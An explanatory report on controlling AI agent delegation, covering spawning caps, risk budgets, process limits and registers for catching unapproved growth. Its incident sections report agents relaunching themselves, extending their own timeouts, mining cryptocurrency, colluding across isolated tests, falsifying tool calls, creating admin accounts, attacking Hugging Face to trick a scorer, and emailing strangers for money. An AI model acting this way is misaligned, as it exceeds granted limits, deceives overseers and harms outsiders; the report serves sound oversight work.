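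Two agents with the same parent can't message each other in L3M unless a grant allows it. For jobs that need both private data and the internet, Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting the work between an agent that sees the data and another that goes online, with only short messages between them. They also work out how much could leak:

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

If the messages one agent sends to a second always total k bytes, they hold at most 8k bits. However much the second agent then sends out, it can reveal at most 8k bits about the secret data beyond what public information already reveals. This holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate, such as shared files or the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the messages.

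This bound is useful for a large secret, such as a company's source code, but much less useful for card numbers. A 16-digit number takes about 53 bits, so 200 bytes of messages could carry 30 of them. A stricter version would let the first agent answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a fixed question, such as whether a customer was charged twice. Each answer holds at most 1.6 bits, so leaking one card number would take at least 34 answers. Eisenach and colleagues use a similar menu in the opposite direction, to limit how far a web page can influence an agent.

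They tested what L3M's restrictions cost in finished work, using 37 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench and the same model throughout:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, with its permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, without review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools that it can undo or whose reach it limits in advance | 27.0% |

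Without a shell, L3M therefore failed about a third of the tasks it could solve with one. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to a harness they haven't tuned yet. The experiment didn't test delegation, so the case for L3M's limits on child agents rests on the proofs.

### Rights for the five helpers

The owner's approval lets all five helpers read the code and the log copies. The lead can narrow that further without another approval, because each helper is investigating only one cause. Suppose the repair starts at 09:00 and the lead's own rights expire at 15:00. (The times and the division of the code are invented.)

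| Suspected cause | Code the helper may read | Log copies it may read | Rights expire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry code | Payment requests and retries | Outgoing payment requests | 15:00 |
| Repeated queue messages | Queue handling | Queue activity | 15:00 |
| Double clicks at checkout | Checkout page and order creation | Web requests | 12:00 |
| Repeated notices from the card processor | Notice handling | Incoming notices | 15:00 |
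| Billing job that runs twice | Billing job and its schedule | Scheduled jobs | 12:00 |

The limits in the approved request still apply. Each helper also gets its own credential instead of the lead's, can't stop other agents, and can send messages only to the lead. A helper's rights can't outlast the lead's, which end at 15:00, so if the lead starts the queue helper at 11:00 and asks for six hours, the helper gets four.

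Limits this tight will sometimes get in the way. If the fault involves both the retry code and the queue, neither helper can see all of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* predicts that agents will fairly often find they need more than they were given, because budgets are hard to estimate in advance. Here the lead can pass the relevant lines from one helper to another, since the owner approved all five to read all of this material. If a helper needs the live records, the lead has to go back to the person responsible for them.

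The reviewer should include the lead when working out what the group can do together. The helpers can't send anything out of the company, but their reports go to the lead, which has a shell for running the tests. If that shell can reach the internet, the payment code could leave the company that way, though card details couldn't because the log copies don't contain any. If the tests can run offline, the company can protect the code by turning off the shell's internet access until the repair is finished.

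## Limiting the number of agents and their spending

The five helpers on the payment repair have narrow, read-only rights, and the owner has forbidden them to start other agents. If the harness let them do so anyway, and each new agent had no more access than its parent, the subset rule would still be met, but the agents could cost thousands of dollars. The owner therefore also needs to limit the number of agents and their spending.

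### How large a tree can get

Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent may start. If every agent starts b others and the tree has a depth of d generations, the total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying by b gives bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1). Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the two ends, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, and

N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With a fan-out of 1, the tree is a single chain of d + 1 agents, where d is the depth. A fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3 give 624/4 = 156 agents. At $24 each for the six-hour job, they cost $3,744 in total.

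| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 agents, $72 | 7 agents, $168 | 15 agents, $360 |
| 3 | 4 agents, $96 | 13 agents, $312 | 40 agents, $960 |
| 5 | 6 agents, $144 | 31 agents, $744 | 156 agents, $3,744 |

The last generation has 125 of the 156 agents. Removing it saves $3,000, while reducing the fan-out from 5 to 4 saves $1,704. An owner who wants to change only one setting should usually reduce the depth.

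The formula gives the largest possible tree only if the fan-out limit counts every subagent an agent ever starts. Many products count only those still running.

### What a cap counts

A cap can apply to one agent, one tree or a whole account. A cap of five per agent still allows 156 agents, as above. A cap of ten per tree allows ten, whatever the tree's shape, but a second lead agent would start a new tree with its own ten. An account-wide cap covers both trees, but a runaway payment repair could then use up the capacity that another team needs.

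A cap can also count either the agents alive at once or all the agents ever started. Ten agents alive at once cost at most $40 an hour, but they can go on costing that much for weeks. A cap on agents ever started has the opposite weakness, since ten agents that never stop also have no maximum cost. Either kind limits spending only in combination with a time limit:

cost ≤ most agents alive at once × hourly price × length of the job

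cost ≤ agents ever started × hourly price × longest time one agent may run

Most published default limits apply to the number of agents running at once. Claude Code's default is twenty, but according to Anthropic there is no limit on the total number of subagents a session can start. Sessions that use the ultracode effort setting are also exempt from the limit of twenty. By default, nesting stops at three generations, where Claude Code removes the Agent tool from ordinary subagents so that they must do the work themselves. An owner can turn nesting off by setting the depth to 1.

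In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed Codex's default limits as six agents open at once and one generation. OpenAI warned that allowing more generations could cause repeated fan-out, and that the limit of six wouldn't remove the cost of deeper nesting. A cap on simultaneous agents may do little to limit the total, as Codex's spreadsheet feature shows. If a file has 1,000 rows and the worker for each row runs for the default maximum of 30 minutes, Codex never runs more than six workers at once, but the 1,000 workers use 500 agent-hours in total, or $2,000 at the example's price.

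By default, OpenClaw allows each agent up to five active children, lets up to eight subagents run at once overall, and stops nesting at depth 5. Without the overall limit of eight, a full tree would have 3,906 agents. The limit keeps the cost of the lead and its subagents to at most $36 an hour, or $216 for the six-hour repair.

Claude Code's workflows, which run a script that starts agents, limit the total number of agents. The guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run, and the second limit is meant to protect against runaway loops. At $24 each, 1,000 agents would cost $24,000, so this cap would eventually end a loop but wouldn't protect a $200 budget.

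### EffGen's default limits

EffGen is an open-source framework for running agents on small language models. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists a default maximum depth of three and a default maximum of five parallel subagents. The limit of five applies to subagents running at once, not to the total started. When an agent splits a task into twenty parts, EffGen creates records for all twenty subagents, runs five, and starts another whenever one finishes.

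The limit may not cover the whole tree, because each batch of parallel subagents gets its own counter in the published pseudocode. If five running subagents each split their work into five parts, 25 more could run below them. With three generations, the full tree of 156 agents could be running at once. The software may differ from the pseudocode, since Srivastava and colleagues note that it currently keeps records for subtasks instead of building a complete agent for each one. A company could find out by running a nested task and counting the agents.

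### When growth is random

Agents usually start fewer helpers than the limits allow. Suppose each agent starts m others on average. The lead then has m children on average, m² grandchildren, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected size of the whole tree is

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The expected total is 5 agents when m is 0.8 and 20 when m is 0.95. If m is 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before, and if m is above 1, each is larger on average. In both cases the expected total is infinite, and the tree may grow until the money runs out, a cap stops it or the job ends.

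The average tree size is a bad basis for a cap because trees vary so much in size. Suppose m is 0.8 and the number of helpers each agent starts follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events. The average tree has five agents and costs $120, well within the $200 budget. But 45% of trees consist of the lead alone, while about 14% have more than eight agents and go over budget. About one tree in forty has more than 31 agents. A cap at the average of five would cut off 21% of jobs, some of which might need a sixth agent.

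It's also hard to measure m accurately enough. If 100 agents in a trial start 90 others, the true value of m could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the expected size of the tree could be anywhere from about three agents to infinite. A new model or a harder task can change m too.

The average helps predict a typical month's bill. The cap should depend on how much the owner can afford to lose on one job, and the harness should enforce it using a running count of the agents in the actual tree.

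### Charging for risk when an agent gets the power to act

The caps described so far treat an agent that reads logs the same as one that sends refunds. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) argues for treating them differently. Wang considers controlling the danger from spawning with a hard limit on fan-out or a deduction from a risk budget for each new child, but objects that either can prevent useful exploration.

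Suppose twenty agents each draft a fix for the double charges in a separate copy of the code, with no network access. They use computing time but can't damage the live payment service, and comparing twenty fixes may turn up a better one than comparing five. A fan-out limit of five would prevent that wider comparison. A rule that deducts from the risk budget for every child would use up the budget on nineteen fixes that nobody will deploy, as if each agent had the password to the live system. If every child did inherit that password, though, each new agent would add another way for something to go wrong.

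Wang therefore separates permission to work from permission to act. The proposed rule, progressive risk vesting, works like this:

1. The owner defines the catastrophe to prevent and sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that it happens at any point in the job.
2. Every agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. Agents may start more sandboxed agents without using any of the risk budget.
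3. An agent that wants to do something irreversible, or wants a capability that could allow it, applies to a governor. This is software that the agents can't alter. It first checks fixed rules, such as which destinations are allowed.
4. The governor obtains a certificate, which is an upper limit on the probability that this action causes the catastrophe. If the figure is more than what remains of δ, the governor refuses or asks for a narrower request. Otherwise, it deducts the figure and authorises one execution.
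5. The deduction is permanent once the agent has the capability, and a retry needs a new certificate. A request that the governor rejects, or that someone cancels in time, costs nothing.

After a person approves a request, it goes back to the governor, which still requires a certificate and deducts the risk from the risk budget. A parent agent may pass part of its remaining budget to its children but can't copy it, much as an agent in L3M lends model calls to its helpers.

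If the owner of the payment repair sets δ at 5% and each deployment has a certified risk of 1%, the agents can deploy at most five times. That limit is the same whether six agents or sixty drafted the fixes.

The guarantee follows from a basic fact of probability, that the chance of at least one bad event is no larger than the sum of the separate chances:

P(any catastrophe) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ

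Here a₁ is the certified risk of the first authorised action, a₂ that of the second, and so on. The guarantee holds for a tree of any depth, even if the agents tend to fail together and choose what to start next based on what has already happened.

It requires a working sandbox, a secure governor, and a definition of catastrophe that covers the harms the company cares about. Each certificate must also be correct given everything known when the governor approves the request, including how the agents chose that request. Wang doesn't show how to produce such certificates, and warns that a risk score from a trained monitor doesn't automatically count as one.

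Wang illustrates the difficulty with a monitor that is right on average. Suppose half of the proposed fixes are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The monitor can't tell them apart, so it rates every fix at 1%. If the lead tends to send the difficult fixes for deployment, and those are the dangerous half, each deployment has a 2% risk but the governor deducts only 1%. Five such deployments could then carry up to 10% risk under a 5% budget. The same selection can happen at every generation of the tree.

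### Wang's calculations

Wang also applies the branching model to authority. Suppose each agent with authority produces m sandboxed candidates on average, and a share s of them gain authority. Whether this starts a runaway chain of authority depends on m × s, the average number of authorised children per agent. Each agent can produce three candidates without starting a runaway chain, as long as fewer than a third of them gain authority on average.

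The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree. I calculated the middle figure in the last column from Wang's approximation.

| Authorised children per authorised agent | If each authorised agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe | If each has a 0.001% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

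In the bottom row, making each agent 500 times safer barely helps. At 1.4 authorised children per agent, there is a 51.10% chance that the tree never dies out. If it doesn't, the endless series of risky actions eventually leads to a catastrophe, however small each risk is. Real jobs end, so this isn't a forecast, and Wang recommends using the model as a diagnostic. The model is also based on the assumption that agents fail independently, but Wang points out that agents which share an AI model or a tool can fail together.

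The model can also provide a target for the payment repair. With a 5% budget and a 1% charge per action, the expected charges stay within the budget if the average number of authorised children per agent is at most 0.8. At 0.8, the expected total is five authorised agents. But as Wang notes, a particular tree can be much larger than expected, so the governor still has to enforce the limit on every job.

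Wang also shows how to divide a risk budget and a computing budget among agents with different roles. Each budget sets a minimum value that an agent should gain per unit of risk or computing. If each extra authorised child adds less value per unit of risk than the one before, an agent should keep adding children until that value falls below the minimum for risk. This controls the expected use of the budgets over many jobs, but not their use on any single job.

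Wang compared the two ways of charging for risk by simulating 200,000 jobs, using half to choose the number of candidates and half to measure the results. Each candidate had a random quality between 0 and 1 and a computing cost of 0.004. The parent acted on the candidate that scored highest on a noisy test. The risk budget was 5% and the charge was 1%.

Charging for every candidate when it was spawned allowed at most five candidates, and five was also the best number. Charging only for the chosen candidate raised the best number to fourteen, and average quality minus computing cost rose from 0.6971 to 0.7372, or about 6%.

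This result follows mostly from the set-up. The first rule permanently counts discarded candidates against the budget, so it can't allow a sixth candidate. If discarding a candidate restored its share of the budget, the parent could test candidates in groups of five, and much of the difference might disappear. The simulation also didn't include any language models. Wang proposes tests with disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks, but doesn't report any.

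Progressive risk vesting doesn't limit the computing bill. A tree of 156 sandboxed log readers would use none of the risk budget but still cost $3,744. Wang acknowledges that a sandboxed tree can use unlimited computing and that separate limits on computing and simultaneous agents are still needed. A company could use Wang's rule to decide which agents may deploy a fix or send a refund, but it would also need a cost-based cap on the number of helpers.

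### Making an agent keep some of the work

Some growth is useless because no agent does the work. A helper assigned to examine the retry code could pass the whole assignment to a new agent, which could do the same, and each handoff would cost $24.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe a rule in their coding agent Volt that prevents a subagent from handing over all of its work. When a subagent wants to start another, it must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping. If it can't name anything it will keep, the harness rejects the call and tells it to do the work itself. The retry helper could hand over "check the timeout settings" and keep "check how the code repeats a payment", but it couldn't hand over the whole investigation.

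Ehrlich and Blackman set no depth limit because they argue that responsibility shrinks at every step, so the chain must end. That conclusion depends on how much work each agent keeps. If each kept a tenth of what it received, about 12% would remain after twenty handovers. The rule also relies on the model's own description of the work it keeps, and the paper doesn't explain how the harness would recognise a false or trivial description, such as "I will review the result".

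The rule has three exceptions. The lead agent is exempt because it has no parent, and read-only exploration agents are exempt because they can't start other agents. The third exception is much wider, because an agent that splits its work into independent parallel tasks doesn't have to keep any of it. The lead could start five helpers in parallel, each helper could do the same, and the tree could reach 156 agents without the rule applying.

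Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they measured how well Volt answered questions about long texts, which barely tested whether the rule can stop an agent that keeps delegating. The rule is an easy way to prevent pointless handovers, and an owner should combine it with a cap on the whole tree of agents.

### Limits in the operating system

A harness can't count an agent that it didn't start, such as one launched from a shell. The operating system can count that agent if it runs as a process (a running program with its own ID and memory) on the same machine, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, creates every process.

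*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a harness that runs each agent as an ordinary process. An agent delegates by starting another copy of the same program with a new assignment, so an administrator can use the operating system's existing limits. On Linux, ulimit can cap the number of processes belonging to one user, and cgroups can cap the processes, memory and processor time of a group of programs and everything they start. These limits are old protections against fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves. The limits also apply to subagents launched through the shell.

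In one of Ke's trial runs, an agent had to search 1,000 files but was allowed only eight turns, so it had a good reason to start other agents. It started ten workers, and some of those started another 25 between them, making a tree of 36 sessions over three levels. If every session had the same eight-turn limit, together they could take 288 turns. Agents can also pool their effort across budgets that were meant to be separate, so the group needs a limit as well as each agent.

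Process limits are a poor substitute for a spending limit. In Quine, the process on the company's machine sends text to a model running elsewhere and waits for the answer, which takes very little memory or processor time. The kernel has no information about the price of that answer. Ordinary commands also count toward a cap on processes, so if the owner sets it at six, the lead may be unable to run its tests.

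An agent in Quine can also replace itself with a fresh copy that has an empty context window but the same process ID. Ke reports a run in which an agent did this about twelve times to get through 279,000 tokens of text, yet remained one operating-system process throughout. If an agent rents a cloud machine, the local limits don't apply to anything that runs there.

For the payment repair, the owner could set a process limit somewhat above what the tests need. This would stop a large number of agents from starting through the shell. The harness would enforce the exact limit of six agents, and a separate meter would track spending.

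### Dividing a budget or sharing it

The spending limit can be a single pool of $200 that all the agents share, or each helper can get a fixed share that also has to pay for any agents below that helper.

The table compares the two methods, assuming that every agent starts at once and each helper's share is fixed at $24. The lead has its own $24 under the second method.

| What happens | Agents | One pool of $200 | $24 for each helper and its descendants |
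| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No helper starts others | 6 | The job finishes with $56 left | The job finishes with $56 left |
| One helper starts five | 11 | Everything stops after 4 hours 33 minutes | That branch stops after 1 hour and the rest finish |
| Every helper starts five | 31 | Everything stops after 97 minutes | Every branch stops after 1 hour and the lead continues |
| The tree grows one more generation | 156 | Everything stops after 19 minutes | Every branch stops after about 12 minutes and the lead continues |

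The fixed shares stop a growing branch sooner and protect the others from it. They also cap total spending at $144, however many agents the helpers start. With a shared pool, one helper's extra agents can use up the budget and stop the other four helpers and the lead before any of them has reported.

A shared pool works better than fixed shares when work is uneven. If the helper studying double clicks finishes in an hour, it has spent $4 and no longer needs the other $20. Other agents can use that money if it is in a pool. With fixed shares, the harness has to collect it and lend it out again, as L3M does with model calls.

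A harness can divide time in the same way. One algorithm in the EffGen paper sets each child's time limit to the parent's limit divided by the number of subtasks. If the lead has six hours and every agent splits its work five ways, each helper gets 72 minutes, each agent in the next generation gets about 14, and each agent in the last gets just under three. Each generation uses at most six agent-hours, so all 156 agents use at most 24 agent-hours and cost at most $96. But an agent with three minutes may not have time to read much of a log file.

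In the paper's list of default settings, each child instead gets half of its parent's time, which raises the total to about 152 agent-hours, or $609. The tree's cost stays under control only if the children's shares add up to no more than the parent's.

If a shared pool has $24 left and two agents check the balance at the same moment, both may start a helper even if the money covers only one. The harness should therefore reserve the money in the same step that approves the spawn. It also has to check spending often. A tree of 156 agents costs $10.40 a minute, so it could overspend by $52 if the meter updates only every five minutes.

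For the payment repair, fixed shares are better because the five causes are independent and the owner has already approved a price for each. The harness would allow six agents over the whole job, including any that have finished, and stop all of them at 15:00. It would also warn each helper when $2 of its share remained, which at $4 an hour leaves half an hour to write up its findings.

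## Finding and stopping growth that nobody approved

The owner of the payment repair has capped the job at six agents and set the harness to stop them all at 15:00. These limits cover only growth that the harness or the spending meter detects. In five cases since 2024, agents gained capacity in ways that the people responsible hadn't planned for and often weren't monitoring.

### More copies and more time

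In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system that proposed machine learning experiments, wrote and ran the code for them, and drafted papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one run in which the system wrote experiment code that launched the system again, and the number of running programs kept growing until a person stepped in. In other runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

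Neither event requires a wish to survive or spread. Programmers sometimes accidentally write scripts that call themselves, and they often lengthen a timeout when a script exceeds it. The developers had done little to isolate the system from the machine it ran on, so a coding mistake could use up the machine's capacity.

A count of running processes would have revealed the relaunching quickly, and an operating-system cap would have stopped it. Storing the time limit where the agent can't edit it would protect it, and occasional checks would show whether the limit in force is still the one somebody approved.

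### Computing power taken from another job

*Let It Flow*, a 2025 paper from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success. In the setup it describes, one program sent out the training tasks, another ran them in sandboxes, and a third managed the text passing between the model and its sandbox.

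The researchers reported that during training the agent used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither was part of any assigned task. A firewall alerted them by flagging suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a network misconfiguration or an intruder, but when they compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they saw that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

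That comparison is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why the agent issued them. The researchers interpreted the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training. The model may instead have reproduced commands from its training text, or followed instructions that someone had planted in a task. Knowing whose account received the cryptocurrency would help to distinguish these explanations.

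The owner of the processors could have found the problem by comparing their workload with the training schedule. An alert on new outside connections also works, as the firewall's did here. Counting agents wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the agent added none and used processors already assigned to the training job.

### Jobs with no end

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, tried four ways to trap them in a loop.

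The first attempt failed because Ash, an agent the researcher had asked to watch its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to keep writing the time into a file and check that the file stayed up to date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left its own two scripts running. The third attempt led to six minutes of confusion in which another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a twin.

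In the fourth case, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the text that one of Ke's agents processed in a single run, so a spending alert probably wouldn't have gone off. The useful warning signs were a scheduled job with no end date and two scripts that had outlasted the request they were created for.

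A person had deliberately set up this loop, so it's weak evidence that agents seek resources on their own. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely used the scheduling features to act independently unless someone told them to, although those features were unreliable for part of the study. In an earlier false alarm, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down, then learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

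### Separate agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service meant for installing software. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

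These agents gained capacity mainly by joining together, so a limit on spawning wouldn't have stopped this growth. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The result resembled a lead agent with subagents, but it wouldn't appear in any record of spawns. The agents also, in effect, pooled their budgets. Some looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to spend it on experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group.

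The two investigations differ on why the agents wanted extra capacity. OpenAI's incident report says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. In both accounts, the agents used the extra capacity to try to pass a test.

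The evidence for this comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is more informative than a justification addressed to a reviewer but still isn't proof of motive. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period in scope, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. One reader, commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

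Human choices also explain much of what happened. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. The newsletter One Useful Thing points out that nobody had set up any of the agents to ask a person for anything.

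OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy traffic crashed the service, responders found an unauthorised user account and took the service offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

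The attack on Hugging Face then took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to the tests.

If a rule had barred these agents from communicating, any message between them would have been a reason to stop the test, whatever its content. The alert in June did find the channel, but the company also needed a rule that an unapproved channel halts the job until someone with authority allows it to continue.

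Agents may also meet outside a company's network, where its monitoring doesn't reach. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more websites where agents had gathered, after Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. People believe those agents were OpenAI's, but that belief is weaker evidence than the company's records would be.

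### Money from strangers

iLands is a platform where users create AI agents with a name, a memory and a balance of tokens. Here, tokens are a currency that pays for the agent's computing. In a statement by the founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) reposted, 1,000 tokens cover about $1 of computing, new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate, the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. An agent that reaches zero goes dormant, but can recover.

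By September 2026, these agents were emailing strangers for money. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists offers including a $20 fact check and descriptions of surveillance footage. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, estimated that he received 40 emails in a week, most of them seeking donations or paid work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that an agent offered another researcher, Toby Walsh, a $20 portrait and described the payment as vital to its survival.

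Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) interprets the agents as earning money to keep themselves running. In the emails, agents ask for money and sometimes give that reason, but a language model can write a plea for survival as easily as a sales pitch, so the emails don't show that an agent wants to survive.

Tang said a review had found no platform instruction or human direction behind the emails to Sebo. But people had set up the agents, and PawLogic had designed the conditions they worked in. The company's launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), describes scarcity as a natural constraint and says an agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens. Its website, iLands (2026), features an agent called Pip whose email to a philosopher led to paid work. A developer who gives an agent a shrinking balance, an email account and a way to earn shouldn't be surprised if it asks people for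 money without being told to.

Requests to strangers also seem to supply only a small part of the agents' capacity. Tang has said that users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia, which cited an article in *Nature*. JayJay, a software developer, takes a milder view of the emails in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*. The iLands agent that emailed JayJay identified itself as an AI and offered relevant research for $20. JayJay found the email reasonable but worried about how many such emails agents could send.

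The recipients' complaints made the problem public, and iLands added an unsubscribe link. The company could have found the problem earlier if it had set up an alert for whenever an agent first contacts someone outside the platform. Anyone who runs an agent with its own balance can also check whether it has spent more than they have paid in, which would mean that it got money from somewhere else.

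### A register of agents

To notice unapproved growth, a company first needs a register of every agent that is supposed to exist. The harness should create each entry before the agent starts and store it where no agent can change it. Agents' own records aren't enough, because agents can falsify them. In the Hugging Face case, at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, which displayed one command while the agent ran another. The falsified calls that investigators saw were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out others that were better hidden.

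This is how the register might describe the helper that studies repeated queue messages in the payment repair:

| Field | Entry | Growth it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | Repair-03 | A running agent that nobody registered |
| Parent | The lead agent | A helper that started its own helpers |
| Approver | The budget owner | A spawn that no authorised person allowed |
| Start and expiry | 09:00 to 15:00 | An agent or script that outlasts the job |
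| Credentials | Its own, read-only | Borrowed or extra access |
| May contact | The lead only | Agents that join up |
| Funding | $24 from the repair budget | Money from another budget or a stranger |
| Location | One session on the company's server | A rented machine or idle server |
| Scheduled jobs | None | A task that starts again after the repair |

As with any approval, the approver has to be a person or a rule that a person wrote, so "lead agent" isn't a valid entry. The register should also include standing permissions. One Useful Thing describes an agent that unexpectedly emailed its user's colleague. The user then remembered having given it permission to send email. Investigators will spend less time on cases like that if they can look up old permissions.

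The idea of giving agents identifiers that lead to a responsible person predates most current agents. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) suggested one for each running agent, similar to a business registration. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed making information about an agent available to outsiders who deal with it. With that information, someone who received an iLands email could find out whom to complain to.

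An identifier helps outsiders only if the agent presents it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so they wouldn't have presented an accurate one. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations because the same credentials, server name and outside account appeared in both.

### Comparing the records

The register lists what should be running. The company then needs records that the agents don't control, to find out what is actually running:

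| Compare the register with | What a mismatch could mean |
| --- | --- |
| The harness's open sessions | An agent has outlived its expiry, or somebody has woken a finished one |
| Processes and rented machines | An agent started another through a shell or a cloud account |
| Active credentials and recent logins | Two agents share a password, or a password still works after its agent has ended |
| Bills for models and machines | More agents are running, or the approved ones run longer or cost more |
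| Messages and payments | Agents are working together, or someone else is funding them |

The comparison has to cover both processes without a register entry and registered agents without a process, since a missing agent may have moved to another machine. No single record includes every agent. The process list on the company's server won't show an agent on a rented machine, but the cloud bill will include the rental, possibly days later. An agent on an idle server that the company already owns won't add to the bill, but it will appear in that server's process list if someone checks.

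A person can match the identifiers of six agents by hand every hour. A company with thousands of agents needs a program to do the matching and pass only the mismatches to a person.

New communication channels, new accounts or passwords, and new scheduled jobs are worth an immediate alert, because they let growth continue after the original agent has stopped. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If the first unexpected administrator account had triggered an alert and somebody had acted on it, responders would have had far less to clean up.

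Each alert therefore needs an owner and a default action. In the payment repair, if a helper contacts anyone but the lead, the harness could pause both agents and notify the budget owner. Pausing a read-only helper for half an hour by mistake does little harm. The default might differ for an agent halfway through sending refunds, because a sudden stop could cause damage.

### A bill for $192

Suppose the payment repair finishes and the bill is $192. The six approved agents, running for six hours at $4 per agent-hour, should have cost at most $144. The extra $48 pays for 12 more agent-hours, the equivalent of two more agents for the whole six hours.

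The bill is still below the $200 budget, so a budget alert wouldn't have gone off. It also doesn't prove that there were two extra agents. Twelve agents running for one hour each would cost the same, as would the original six running for two hours too long. An hourly breakdown separates some of these possibilities:

| Hourly charges | Total | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $24 for eight hours | $192 | The six agents ran two hours over |
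| $32 for six hours | $192 | Two extra agents ran throughout, or the price was a third higher |
| $24 for five hours, then $72 for one | $192 | A burst of twelve extra agents, or one very expensive task |

Before treating the difference as unapproved growth, the owner should rule out the innocent explanations:

- The price changed, or the harness switched to a more expensive model. At $5.33 an hour, the original six agents would cost $192.
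- The bill includes tax, storage or other services that the $144 estimate left out.
- Another team used the same account, or charges from an earlier job arrived late.
- A service failed and the agents repeated their requests, so they used more tokens than usual.
- Somebody approved more agents or more time, but nobody updated the register.

The last of these is a record-keeping failure, which the owner should still correct. Whoever switched to a more expensive model may have meant no harm, but the switch is still growth in capacity, and the owner's approval explicitly excluded it.

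The owner should also check how long each agent ran. The rights of two helpers expired at 12:00. If the harness stopped them then, the approved agents used only 30 agent-hours, which cost $120. That leaves $72 unexplained, enough to run three more agents for six hours. An owner who compares the bill only with the approved maximum will miss any growth that fits within the unused part of that maximum.

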